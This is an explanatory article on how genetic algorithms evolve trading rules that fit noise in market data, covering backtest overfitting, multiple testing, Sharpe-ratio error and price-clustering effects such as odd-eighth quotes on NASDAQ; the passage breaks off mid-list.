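# Genetic algorithms and spurious trading signals: how evolved rules fit noise in market data, and why this is hard to detect before deployment

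## How does a genetic algorithm search for a trading rule?

A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and builds new candidates mostly from pieces of the high scorers, so scores tend to rise from one generation to the next. John Holland developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers have since used it on problems such as factory scheduling. In 1992 John Koza extended it to formulas and small computer programs, under the name *genetic programming*. Finance researchers often call both methods genetic algorithms.

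Investors hoped to use this method to evolve a trading rule, a function that turns past market data into a decision to buy, sell or stay out. Allen and Karjalainen (1999) described one such search from beginning to end in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*. They looked for rules for when to hold the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using daily closing prices from 1928 to 1995. When tested on prices from after the search period, the evolved rules did not reliably beat simply holding the index once trading costs were included. The design is simple enough to follow in full, and newer systems still use much the same core loop.

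### Rules as trees

An investor who follows one of these rules is always either "in" the market, earning the return on the index, or "out" of it, earning interest on Treasury bills. A buy signal moves the investor in if they are out, and a sell signal moves them out if they are in. Otherwise the position stays the same. Allen and Karjalainen left out short selling (betting on a fall) because it is awkward to do for a whole index at once.

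Genetic programming stores each rule as a tree. Each junction holds a function, the branches below it supply its inputs, and the tips hold prices or constants. Allen and Karjalainen allowed some functions that produce numbers, including today's closing price, the average, maximum or minimum of past prices over a chosen number of days, ordinary arithmetic, and a "lag" that shifts a calculation some days into the past. The other functions produce true or false, and these were greater than, less than, *and*, *or*, *not*, and if-then-else. The function at the top must be a true-or-false one, so every tree, however strange, gives a usable signal, with true for buy and false for sell.

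Two rules that traders used long before any of this look as follows.

```
 50-day moving average        30-day range break

        <                            >
      /   \                        /   \
 average   price              price   maximum
    |                                    |
   50                                   30
```

The moving-average rule signals "buy" when today's close is above the average of the past 50 days, a crude sign of an upward trend. The range-break rule is stricter and signals "buy" only when today's close is above the highest close of the past 30 days.

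The S&P 500 rose from 17 in early 1928 to 615 at the end of 1995, so a rule with a fixed price threshold, such as "buy above 100", would mean different things in different decades. Allen and Karjalainen therefore divided each price by its own average over the previous 250 trading days, roughly a year, which keeps the numbers near 1. They drew the random constants in the rules from between 0 and 2.

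### One run, step by step

A run begins with 500 random trees. To make each one, the computer picks a function that returns true or false for the top, fills each of its inputs with a random function of the right type, and continues down until every branch ends in a price or a constant. The only market knowledge used at this point is what went into the list of functions.

The computer then scores each tree with a *backtest*, a simulation of how the rule would have traded on five years of past prices. This score is the tree's *fitness*. To breed a new rule, the algorithm draws two parents at random, with better-ranked rules more likely to be chosen, and combines them by *crossover*, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a branch of the same type from the other.

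Suppose one parent has an *and* at the top, with the 50-day rule on its left branch and some unrelated test on its right. The cut happens to fall on the right branch. The other parent contains the 30-day rule, and the algorithm copies that into the gap. The child is the one that Allen and Karjalainen use as their illustration:

```
               and
            /       \
          <           >
        /   \       /   \
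   average  price price  maximum
      |                     |
     50                    30
```

The child rule signals "buy" only when both parent rules would. If the index is at 102, its 50-day average is 100 and its 30-day high is 104, the moving-average rule alone would put the investor in the market, but the child rule keeps the investor out.

The algorithm scores the child and substitutes it for an existing rule, chosen at random with a bias towards the worst rules. Occasionally, it uses a new random tree in place of the second parent. This is called *mutation*, and it helps prevent the rules from all becoming near-copies of one another. Each generation consists of 500 children. The run stops after 50 generations, or earlier if 25 generations pass without improvement on a separate two-year period of prices.

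A full run therefore scores 500 rules at the start and up to 25,000 afterwards. Each scored rule is a *trial*, a term that is important in the statistics. Allen and Karjalainen made 100 runs for each level of trading costs, so each set of results came from as many as two and a half million trials.

The evolved rules had between nine and 94 nodes, and much of their structure was redundant, such as duplicated branches. One large tree was equivalent to holding the index whenever the adjusted price was above about 0.89. Another compared yesterday's price with a moving average whose window depended on the price level: three or four days in falling markets, 16 days when the index stood 10% above its yearly average, and longer beyond that. A person would be unlikely to write that rule down in advance. Allen and Karjalainen interpreted it as a hypothesis that shares generally rise but are prone to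 corrections after long rallies. That seems sensible, but they interpreted the rule only after the search had picked it.

Newer systems mostly keep this loop but change its parts. In *The Time Value of Evolution*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) still express each trading program as a typed tree, now with four true-or-false outputs for entering and leaving bets on a rise and bets on a fall. But a language model makes the mutations by rewriting a plain-English description of the strategy and then translating it into the tree. Their runs are also much smaller, at 256 candidates each.

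### What the score measures

Allen and Karjalainen's fitness is the profit that a rule would have made over and above buying the index on the first day and selling it on the last. In words:

fitness = index returns on "in" days + interest on "out" days − trading costs − the buy-and-hold return

The returns are logarithmic, so they add up across days. *Transaction costs* are what an investor loses on each trade to commissions and to the gap between buying and selling prices. Allen and Karjalainen charged 0.25% on each purchase and each sale in their main experiments. Rules evolved under higher charges traded less often, averaging about 18 trades a year at 0.1%, 3.8 at 0.25% and 1.4 at 0.5%.

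In that formula, the index returns on "in" days appear in both the rule's profit and the buy-and-hold return, so they cancel. This leaves the interest earned on "out" days minus the index's return on those days, less costs. A rule can therefore beat buy-and-hold only by being out of the market when the market falls. Over five years of prices, a rule that was out for one terrible month would score well, even if it was out by chance.

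A fitness score can favour the wrong rules even when the data contain no noise. Menoita and Silva (2025), in *Evolving Financial Trading Strategies with Vectorial Genetic Programming*, evolved rules on about seven years of daily prices for Coty, Coca-Cola and a Portuguese share index. They first used return on investment as the fitness score, and found that some rules did well by never trading, since a rule that never trades never loses. So they gave inactive rules the worst possible score. They then multiplied the return by the share of trades that made money, but only when the return was positive, because multiplying a loss by a fraction makes it look smaller (a 20% loss with a 30% win rate would become a 6% loss). These changes are reasonable, but Menoita and Silva chose them after seeing what the search produced.

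### Why anyone used evolution for this

Earlier researchers had mostly tested familiar rules, one family at a time. A typical example is the filter rule, which is to buy after a rise of, say, 5% and sell after a fall of 5%. Whoever chose those families may have had a fair idea of which had worked, in which case a test on the same decades of prices overstates their performance. Economists call this data snooping. Allen and Karjalainen instead let the algorithm compose the rule, using only prices from before the test period. It searches over the form of the rule as well as its parameters, so nobody has to settle on a moving average beforehand and search only for the number of days. The economist Paul Weller made the same case for currency trading in a lecture slide, *Previous work in FX markets*. He argued that earlier studies had picked a few rules after the fact and never tested them on fresh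 data, whereas genetic programming could test a very broad class of rules on data that the search had not used.

Genetic algorithms also had a technical appeal, because a small change to a rule can make its profit jump. Lengthening a window from 50 days to 51 may change nothing, or it may add or remove one large trade. Methods that improve a solution by following a slope have none to follow here, while a genetic algorithm needs only a score. The method had also had striking successes elsewhere. In *Perils and Promise of Evolutionary Computation on Wall Street*, a chapter of the book *Nerds on Wall Street*, David Leinweber recalls robots that started out bumping into things and evolved into something like a drill team. Leinweber became, in the chapter's words, "a major cheerleader" for artificial evolution in finance.

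Allen and Karjalainen cite one of Koza's demonstrations of the method's power. The task was to find the correct truth table for a small logic circuit with six yes-or-no inputs. There are 64 input combinations and so 2⁶⁴ possible tables. Genetic programming needed no more than 160,000 candidates to find the right one with 99% probability. A random search through ten million tables never got more than 52 of the 64 entries right.

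Unlike a trading rule's score, the circuit's score in that example is exact. A table with 60 correct entries is better than one with 52, and a perfect score means that the search has found the answer. A trading rule's score reflects both merit and luck, and the algorithm uses that total score to choose which rules to breed.

The researcher still influences the search by choosing the functions that the algorithm combines into rules. Allen and Karjalainen conceded that functions resembling well-known rules could reintroduce data snooping, and they tried to limit this risk by using only simple ones that traders had relied on for decades.

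### Data for the search and data for the test

The usual protection is to test a rule on prices that played no part in producing it. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard terms. *In-sample* performance is measured on the data used to design the strategy, and *out-of-sample* performance is measured on other data. A *holdout* is a stretch of history that the researcher sets aside for the out-of-sample test. The test is meant to detect *overfitting*, in which a rule fits the accidents of one data set, such as which weeks happened to be bad, and does worse on new data.

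Allen and Karjalainen split their data into three periods. In the earliest of their ten splits, the algorithm computed fitness on 1929–1933. After each generation, it tested the current best rule on 1934–1935 and saved it only if it beat the best rule saved so far. The years 1936–1995 were the holdout. The 1934–1935 period serves as a filter against overfitting, but the search uses it up to 51 times in a run, so those two years also count as in-sample. Siper and colleagues use the same three-part scheme over shorter periods, with four months for training, one for validation, a three-day gap, and one held-out month for testing.

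### Why markets are a hard place to learn

Kelly and Xiu (2023), in their survey *Financial Machine Learning*, explain that these precautions have so little data to work with because traders compete. If a pattern in prices reliably predicted a rise, traders would buy until the pattern was gone, so most of what remains in price movements is a response to unforeseen news, which is noise to a forecaster. In Allen and Karjalainen's data, the rise from 17 to 615 over 68 years works out at about 0.02% per trading day, while the standard deviation of daily returns in their tests was a little over 0.8%. The daily noise is therefore about forty times as large as the trend.

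More data would help, but market history can't be collected on demand the way photographs can for an image classifier. There is only one history of the S&P 500, so nobody can rerun the 1970s to see whether a rule that did well would do well again, and new prices accumulate only as time passes. Old prices may be a poor substitute because, as Kelly and Xiu note, investors learn, regulations and technology change, and a pattern that once held may have since disappeared.

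The *Sharpe ratio* helps us work out how much we can learn about a strategy from a given length of history. It is the strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, and is usually stated per year. If a strategy earns 8% a year when Treasury bills pay 3%, and its excess returns have a standard deviation of 10%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Unlike total profit, the ratio does not grow merely because the backtest is longer.

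An estimate of it from past returns carries an error, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived how large the error is. For a worthless rule the arithmetic is short. Say the true average excess return is zero, there are *q* returns a year, and each has standard deviation σ. Over *T* years the measured average will typically miss zero by σ/√(*qT*). To turn that into a yearly Sharpe ratio, divide by σ and multiply by √*q*. Both σ and *q* cancel, and what is left is

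standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/√*T*

Over five years, a worthless rule therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0, with a standard error of 0.45. The same formula works well enough for rules with some merit, because Bailey and colleagues' correction for a non-zero ratio is tiny with daily data. A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years before its expected result was two standard errors above zero. Each sealed test in Siper and colleagues' design lasts one month, which gives a standard error of about 3.5. Any one test provides almost no evidence about a rule, and Siper and colleagues average over 90 runs in three markets.

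Because *q* drops out, switching from daily to hourly prices does not make the estimate for a worthless rule any more precise. Hourly prices give the search many more data points, and so more detail to fit, but they cover the same number of years.

If anything, the rule of thumb understates the error, because it assumes that returns are independent and follow a bell curve, and real returns often don't meet either condition. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list that assumption among the common errors in using the ratio. A genetic algorithm tests many strategies and keeps the best, and failing to adjust for this is another error on their list. With an error of 0.45, about one worthless rule in 44 will show a five-year Sharpe ratio above 0.9 by luck. In a starting population of 500 worthless rules, that is about eleven, and these are the most likely to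 become parents.

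## How can the parity of a price come to look predictive?

A share price counted in cents is either even or odd. There is no obvious reason why a share that closes at $50.42 should do better the next day than one that closes at $50.43, so if a search returns a rule that depends on the parity of the price, the most likely explanation is luck. This example is invented, not taken from a documented trading system, though some of the documented flukes below are just as strange. It uses simulated prices because real prices show patterns around round numbers, which a later section covers.

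Parity is a *feature*, meaning any quantity computed from the data that a rule may use. A *spurious signal* is a pattern that predicts returns in the data searched but not in new data.

### A coin flip on five years of noise

Suppose a computer generates a share price by adding a random rise or fall each day, with no trend. If the price is around $50 and a typical daily move is 1%, the price travels about 50 cents a day, and whether it lands on an even or an odd cent is practically a coin toss. The rule is to buy for one day after an even close and to bet on a fall for one day after an odd one. Here are eight invented days, picked to flatter the rule:

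| Close | Parity | Next day's change | Rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | even | +$0.42 | +$0.42 |
| $50.42 | even | −$0.31 | −$0.31 |
| $50.11 | odd | −$0.57 | +$0.57 |
| $49.54 | even | +$0.28 | +$0.28 |
| $49.82 | even | +$0.63 | +$0.63 |
| $50.45 | odd | +$0.16 | −$0.16 |
| $50.61 | odd | −$0.49 | +$0.49 |
| $50.12 | even | +$0.22 | +$0.22 |

The rule is right on six days out of eight and makes $2.14, while the share gains 34 cents. Guessing by coin flip would be right at least that often about one time in seven. Picking days on which the rule works is cheating, but a search does something similar when it selects whichever rule best fits a fixed set of days.

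Over five years, or 1,260 trading days, lucky and unlucky days have more time to balance out. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every daily move is exactly 1% up or down. The parity rule will be right on about 630 days, with a standard deviation of about 18. If it is right on 648, its yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.45, which is one standard error above zero by Lo's formula. If it is right on 670, or 53% of the days, the ratio reaches 1.0 and the backtest shows a gain of about 16% a year. That takes 40 more correct days than expected, and a worthless rule has about one chance in 80 of getting them.

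The search can also choose the rule's direction. "Buy on odd, sell on even" earns exactly what "buy on even, sell on odd" loses, so before trading costs one of the two nearly always shows a profit. On pure noise, the better of the two has an average five-year Sharpe ratio of 0.36.

Trading costs would wipe out any profit from this rule on its own. Parity changes on about half of all days, so a rule that moved in and out of the market with it would trade some 126 times a year. At the 0.25% per trade that Allen and Karjalainen charged, that comes to more than 30% a year. Parity is more likely to survive these costs as a small part of a slower rule, such as one that uses it to choose which of a moving average's buy signals to act on. It then affects only a few trades a year, so good and bad luck are even less likely to average out.

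### The best of many worthless rules

One chance in 80 is small for a rule proposed in advance, but a genetic algorithm scores thousands of rules and returns the best, called the *selected rule*. Suppose it tries *N* independent rules that are all worthless. Over five years, each rule's Sharpe ratio is 0.45 times a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The selected rule's Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.45 times the largest of the *N* draws.

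The largest of *N* draws will be roughly √(2 ln N). The chance that a single draw exceeds *x* shrinks about as fast as e^(−x²/2), so roughly N·e^(−x²/2) of the draws exceed *x*, and this number falls to one when x = √(2 ln N).

That value turns out to be a strict upper limit on the expected maximum, and the proof is short. Call the largest draw *M*, and let *t* be any positive number. Then

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²/2)

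The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because e^(tM) is one of the *N* terms e^(tx), so it can't exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

The limit is somewhat generous. Bailey and colleagues give a closer approximation for large *N*:

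E[M] ≈ (1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability *p*, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. Dividing both results by √5 turns them into five-year Sharpe ratios.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| 25,500 | 1.8 | 2.01 |
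| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 2.35 |

The row for 25,500 corresponds to one full run of Allen and Karjalainen's algorithm, if all its rules were independent. The expected best score rises quickly at first and then slowly. The first 45 rules are enough for a Sharpe ratio of 1, while going from a thousand rules to a million raises the expected best score by only about half. A researcher who tries a few dozen ideas by hand therefore has a problem even without a genetic algorithm.

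In practice the rules in a search overlap, since a 50-day average and a 51-day average give nearly the same signals. The upper limit still applies, because its proof doesn't assume independence, but the actual best score will be lower. An experiment by Bailey and colleagues gives an idea of how much lower. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly calendar rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the level at which to cut a loss, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They put the number of combinations at 8,800. The best rule entered on the 11th business day of the month, held for four days, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. For 8,800 independent rules and a record of that length, the formula predicts about 1.9. It predicts about 1.27 for a hundred independent rules, though a single simulated history isn't enough to estimate the equivalent number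 of independent rules precisely.

A standard test applied to the winner alone gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. The test is correct for a rule chosen in advance, but it does not adjust for the other 8,799 rules. A researcher who runs enough tests is bound to get some impressive results by chance, which statisticians call the problem of *multiple testing*. A later section describes methods that correct for the number of tests.

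The winning calendar rule does match a pattern in the past data. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) gives the example of a simulated price that happens to rise from the 12th to the 17th of each month, so the search picks a rule that buys on the 12th and holds for five days. But the process that generated the prices is as likely to produce a fall as a rise between those dates next month. In a separate simulation, Bailey and colleagues split trendless random paths in half and picked the path with the best first half. Its Sharpe ratio was typically about 1.7 in that half and averaged about zero in the second.

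A search through real share prices can produce something equally strange. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) describes a strategy that buys every New York Stock Exchange company whose ticker symbol, the short letter code that identifies its shares, has S as its third letter, and bets against every company with U in that position. From 1963 to 2015 it returned nearly 6% a year beyond what standard risk factors explain, with very little trading, and it gained almost 50% during the financial crisis. It did better after 1988 than in the years used to develop it. Arnott and colleagues found it by trying all of the thousands of possible letter pairings in the first three positions. They made up the strategy as a warning and regard its success as luck.

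### Combining features

A search can also combine weak features into one rule, which raises the score faster than trying them one at a time. For example, a rule could check whether the price, the number of shares traded, and the day of the month are each even or odd. These three features sort the days into eight groups. The rule can then buy in the groups where the average next-day return was positive and sell in the others.

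Suppose again that returns are pure noise with mean zero and daily standard deviation σ, and that the features split *T* days into *m* equal cells.

1. Each cell holds T/m days, so its average return typically misses zero by σ/√(T/m), which is σ√(m/T).
2. The rule bets in whichever direction paid in that cell, so it earns the size of the average and ignores its sign. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average size is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The rule's expected in-sample profit per day is therefore σ√(2m/(πT)).
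3. The rule's daily standard deviation is still about σ. Dividing by σ and multiplying by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, gives

yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ √(252·2m/(πT))

| Yes-or-no features | Cells | Days per cell | Sharpe ratio on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 630 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 158 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 39 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 10 | 4.0 |

These figures are for *T* = 1,260. The Sharpe ratio doubles with every two extra features, although none of them carries any information. Parity alone gives 0.5, up from 0.36, because the rule can now also buy on both kinds of day or sell on both. In the extreme case, a rule with a separate cell for every day would never be wrong.

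A rule that can also vary the size of its bets does better still. Paulsen and Söhl (2016), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, showed that when an investor picks the best in-sample weights for a set of worthless return streams, the resulting Sharpe ratio follows a chi distribution divided by the square root of the number of years. (A chi variable is the square root of the sum of squares of independent standard normal draws, here one for each stream.) If each cell counts as a stream, eight cells over five years give a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 on average, and 32 cells give about 2.5. These are roughly a quarter higher than the results for equal bets, because fixing the bet size multiplies the average by √(2/π), or about 0.8.

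The formula assumes cells of equal size, which let a rule gain the most from noise. Sensible features rarely produce equal cells. If the price is above its 50-day average, it is probably above its 60-day average too, so a rule that uses both has two large cells and two small ones. Parity splits the days almost in half and is nearly unrelated to any other feature, so adding it nearly doubles the number of useful cells. This makes an arbitrary feature like parity more useful for fitting noise than a sensible one.

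Forecasting formulas have the same problem. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, built a demonstration program that generates 1,250 random returns and tries to predict each one from those before it. The program makes features from sums of recent returns, their powers, their lags and products of all these, and keeps adding those that raise the Sharpe ratio. Within minutes it produces a strategy that looks very profitable. The resulting Sharpe ratios tend to be even higher than those of calendar rules fitted to random prices.

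### Butter in Bangladesh

The best-known example of this kind of fitting uses dairy production to explain the S&P 500. Leinweber (1995), in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, searched a United Nations CD-ROM of statistics from 140 countries for something that would explain about a decade of the index's year-end values. Leinweber avoided interest rates, economic growth and anything else that might plausibly affect the index. Butter production in Bangladesh gave an R² of 0.75, so a straight-line formula based on butter accounted for 75% of the variation in the index. Adding American butter and cheese raised the R² to 0.95, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 0.99.

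This was easy for three reasons. The CD-ROM held a great many series to match against the index, and Leinweber calls the butter result a lucky fishing expedition. There were also only a handful of numbers to match, and even without any searching, five columns of random numbers will on average explain half the variation in 11 data points. Finally, the index and the output of many farms both rose over the period, and two series that both rise over a decade will correlate whatever they measure.

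Leinweber then dropped the sheep data and used only the calendar year. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points, so a formula based on the year alone fitted the index perfectly from 1983 to 1992. It predicted −64,311 for the end of 1993, when the index was actually in the mid-400s. After Leinweber added the 1993 figure and refitted the formula with one more term, it predicted 82,931 for 1994.

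The exercise was meant as a joke with a warning. According to the *Stupid Data Miner Tricks* chapter of *Nerds on Wall Street*, Leinweber's research group first planned to abuse a genetic algorithm to find the wackiest relationships possible, for a set of slides about spurious correlations. The group found that ordinary regression on enough data would do. Newspapers and students of William Sharpe, after whom the Sharpe ratio is named, picked up the story. There was no paper at first, but so many people asked for one that Leinweber eventually wrote it.

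### What evolution adds

Plain regression is enough to produce nonsense. A genetic algorithm adds speed, but it also uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next, which makes each trial on noisy data more likely to find a rule that fits the noise.

Five binary features give 32 cells, and a rule either buys or sells in each. Suppose a search starts with a rule that buys in every cell, then switches one cell at a time to sell, keeping each change that raises the backtest score. After 33 backtests, it has found the best of all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible rules. On pure noise, that rule has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.0, while the best of 33 rules drawn at random would average only about 0.9. A genetic algorithm is less systematic, but it also builds on changes that raised the score. The number of rules it has scored can therefore understate how thoroughly it has searched,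 and a correction based on that number can be too weak.

Crossover makes the problem worse by copying the parity test into other rules. Suppose one rule buys when the price is above its 50-day average and is also an even number of cents. If days with even prices happened to be the better ones in this record, the rule scores higher than similar rules without the parity test. The algorithm then picks it as a parent more often, and the parity test spreads to rules of quite different kinds. Allen and Karjalainen cite a theorem of Holland's that a genetic algorithm gives an exponentially increasing number of trials to the best *observed* fragments. When the score is noisy, many of these fragments rank highest only because of luck.

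After some generations, much of the population may contain the parity test, which might make parity look predictive to a researcher reading the final rules. Their agreement is very weak evidence that parity matters, because the copies descend from one fragment and the algorithm scored all of them on the same days.

David Leinweber recalls a similar case from a real search in *Genetic Algorithm Warning Label*, a section of *Nerds on Wall Street*. An early experiment evolved a variable that subtracted a 7-month average, lagged by 15 months, from a 15-month average, lagged by 7 months. The variable was highly significant by the usual statistics and had a pleasing symmetry, but Leinweber decided that its predictive power was almost certainly spurious and threw it out.

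The variable looks less strange once it is simplified. The first average covers the months from 7 to 21 months ago, and the second covers those from 15 to 21 months ago. Because they overlap, their difference is just 8/15 of the difference between the average over months 7 to 14 and the average over months 15 to 21. So the variable measures whether the series was rising or falling in a period that ended about seven months ago. Somebody could easily invent a reason why that should matter, such as a slow response by companies or investors. Leinweber's account mentions no test on new data, so the verdict rests on judgement about how the search works. The same passage gives good grounds for that judgement by reporting that a genetic algorithm run on randomly generated data can very easily produce models with near-perfect predictive power and coefficients significant at the 0.1% level.

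A parity test can also spread without improving a rule's score, if the rest of the rule scores well. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, studied a puzzle in which an algorithm had to turn a string of 64 zeros and ones into all ones, and earned points only for completing blocks of eight. They expected the genetic algorithm to do well because it could find blocks separately and combine them. It needed 61,334 trials on average, while a simple method that changed one random digit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed 6,179. This was partly due to *hitchhiking*. Once a string had completed a block, its descendants took over the population and carried along any zeros elsewhere in the string.

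That puzzle had no noise in its score. A useless clause in a trading rule can spread the same way, by sitting beside a fragment that scores well, whether the fragment's score comes from a real pattern or from noise. The clause may have no effect on past trades. A condition such as "or the price is odd and more than 30% above its yearly average" never affects a trade if the price never got that high in the search data. It will start to affect trades if the price gets there later, and no backtest on the search data can show how it will perform.

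### Which flukes the rule language can reach

A search can only find rules that its building blocks can express. With an operator for the remainder after division, usually called *modulo*, the parity test needs just a few nodes:

```
            =
          /   \
      modulo   0
      /    \
  price     2
 (in cents)
```

This tree is true when the price is even. Allen and Karjalainen's algorithm could not have built it, because its functions include no modulo and no way to extract a digit. They had also divided each price by its yearly average, so the inputs no longer contained the original number of cents.

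In principle, a rule that uses only comparisons can imitate parity on undivided prices, but it would have to be very long. A share that trades between $40 and $60 can have about 2,000 different prices in whole cents, and the rule would have to isolate each of the roughly 1,000 even ones separately. The largest tree that Allen and Karjalainen describe had 94 nodes.

Parity is easy to express in richer languages. In *grammatical evolution*, a relative of genetic programming, the researcher supplies a grammar and the search writes programs that follow it, so the grammar can allow anything an ordinary programming language does. In free-form code, one short expression can compute the parity of a price, the last digit of the trading volume, or the third letter of a ticker. Each of these splits the days or the shares in a new way, nearly unrelated to the others.

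Removing modulo from the language removes the parity rule but leaves plenty of other ways to fit noise. One common rule holds a share whenever a shorter moving average is above a longer one. Windows of up to 250 days give 31,125 possible pairs. These overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent trials, but the best pair will still look better than it is. Anyone who reads a parity rule will be suspicious of it, but a lucky pair of moving averages looks like ordinary practice. Leinweber makes the same point about the butter formula, noting that a model built on interest rates, economic output and housing starts could have equally good statistics and make no more sense.

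Flukes tend to resemble the building blocks the search was given. Arnott and colleagues describe a search by Chordia, Goyal and Saretto through 2.1 million strategies built from company data, of which 17 passed strict statistical and economic hurdles. One of the 17 ranks companies by their issuance of long-term debt minus their redeemable preferred stock, divided by the minimum rent they have committed to pay four years from now. Every item in that formula comes from company accounts, yet both groups of researchers see little or no economic reason for it to predict returns.

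## Can an odd-looking feature be a real signal?

The obvious defence against spurious rules, throwing out any that make no economic sense, can also discard real signals. It would remove a formula that mixes long-term debt with future rent, and any rule that depends on whether a price is even or odd. But in the early 1990s, whether share prices were even or odd showed which NASDAQ shares were expensive to trade. A related feature, the first digit after the decimal point, has for decades helped to predict the next day's return, though making money from such effects is much harder.

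### Why prices favour some numbers

Until 1997, American exchanges priced most shares in eighths of a dollar. They then moved to sixteenths and, in 2001, to cents. Counted in eighths, a price of 30¼ is even (242) and 30⅛ is odd (241).

If traders had no preference, about half of all prices would fall on odd eighths of a dollar. *Stock Price Clustering and Discreteness* (Harris, 1991) tabulates more than 2,400 closing prices from the last day of 1987. Whole dollars made up 17.3% of them and each of the four odd eighths only about 10%, so in total 41% of the prices were odd and 59% even. Harris found much the same on nearly all other days, and also in a few weeks of New York trades from 1854.

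Harris argues that round prices make haggling quicker. Traders who stick to quarters have fewer possible offers to exchange and are less likely to misunderstand which price they agreed on. Home sellers do something similar, which is why a price like $273,221 is rare. Another possible explanation is that traders round a share's true value and prefer whole dollars. That would make ⅛ and ⅞, which are next to a whole dollar, rarer than ⅜ and ⅝, but Harris found no such difference.

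Clustering was stronger in expensive and volatile shares, and it increased after the crash of October 1987. A share that seldom trades at odd eighths is therefore more likely to be expensive or volatile, but this doesn't show whether its price will rise or fall.

The orders behind the clustering are more informative about which way prices will move. A *limit order* is an instruction to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and it waits until somebody accepts it. Niederhoffer (1965), in *Clustering of Stock Prices*, examined the order books of specialists, the exchange members who managed trading in each share, and found that orders bunched at familiar numbers. A floor trader who knows that many sell orders are waiting at $30 can sell at 29⅞, just ahead of the queue, and the rise may stop there. Niederhoffer found that prices ending in ⅞ were more often highs than lows, and that the opposite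 held at ⅛. Niederhoffer (2010), in a short recollection titled *M.F.M. Osborne*, writes that Osborne, a physicist who studied share prices, thought the daily ratio of such highs and lows was highly predictive, but he gives no test of this.

Niederhoffer and Osborne (1966), in *Market Making and Reversal on the Stock Exchange*, found a much larger effect from one trade to the next. After a fall of an eighth, the next trade was three times as likely to be at a higher price as at a lower one. Much of this is probably the *bid-ask bounce*. If a specialist will buy at 30 (the bid) and sell at 30⅛ (the ask), the recorded price jumps between the two as customers sell and buy. While those quotes last, parity is an excellent predictor of the next change, which can only be a rise after the even price (30).

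An outsider can't profit from it, though. Buying costs 30⅛ and selling brings in 30, so each round trip loses an eighth, or about 0.4%. A backtest that lets the rule trade at the last recorded price would leave out this loss and show a large profit. The predictor also reverses as soon as the specialist raises both quotes by an eighth.

### The missing odd eighths on NASDAQ

On NASDAQ, competing dealers quoted the prices at which they would buy and sell. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that odd-eighth quotes were almost absent for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple. If the best bid and the best ask are both even eighths, the gap between them must be at least a quarter of a dollar. Neither Harris's negotiation explanation nor trading volume and the other usual influences on the gap could account for the missing quotes.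 Christie and Schultz therefore asked whether dealers were implicitly colluding to keep the gap wide.

Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered a rival explanation, *preference trading*. A broker could send an order to a favoured dealer who had promised to match the best price on the market. A dealer who offered a better price might then gain no extra business, so dealers had little reason to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Gaps of a quarter became normal, and shares with such gaps were also quoted mostly in even eighths on other exchanges.

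Godek tested this on 2,486 NASDAQ shares. A model based mainly on price, trading volume and volatility predicted whether odd eighths were rare in a share's quotes with 87% accuracy, compared with 66% for guessing "rare" every time. This is good evidence that ordinary trading conditions mattered, but it doesn't rule out collusion, since colluding dealers might also have found wide gaps easiest to maintain in expensive, volatile and thinly traded shares.

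The two sides also disagreed about how quotes changed after newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Godek notes that Christie, Harris and Schultz looked at five shares that had almost never had odd-eighth quotes, and found that dealers soon began using odd eighths in four of them. Among 2,182 shares, Godek found that the number with plenty of odd-eighth quotes rose only from 811 in May to 834 in June, in line with the existing trend. Both findings could be correct if dealers quickly changed their quotes for a few prominent shares and left most others alone.

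On either explanation, parity was useful information about costs. With a gap of 25 cents, buying a $20 share and selling it again loses 1.25%, even if the quotes don't move. An evolved rule that avoided shares without odd-eighth quotes would have saved money, though this wouldn't have helped it predict returns. Its backtest would show the saving only if it charged each share its own gap.

### One cent from a round number

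The preference for round numbers persisted after the switch to cents. Bhattacharya, Holden and Jacobsen (2012), in *Penny Wise, Dollar Foolish*, studied 137 million trades from 2001 to 2006, using 100 randomly selected companies each year. They counted a trade as a buy if its price was above the midpoint between bid and ask, since the buyer had then probably accepted a waiting sell order. The ratio of buys to sells was highest at prices ending in .99 and lowest at those ending in .01, with smaller peaks and dips around half-dollars, quarters, dimes and nickels.

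They considered three causes:

- Left-digit effect: shoppers and investors read $6.99 as six dollars and something, so it seems much cheaper than $7.00.
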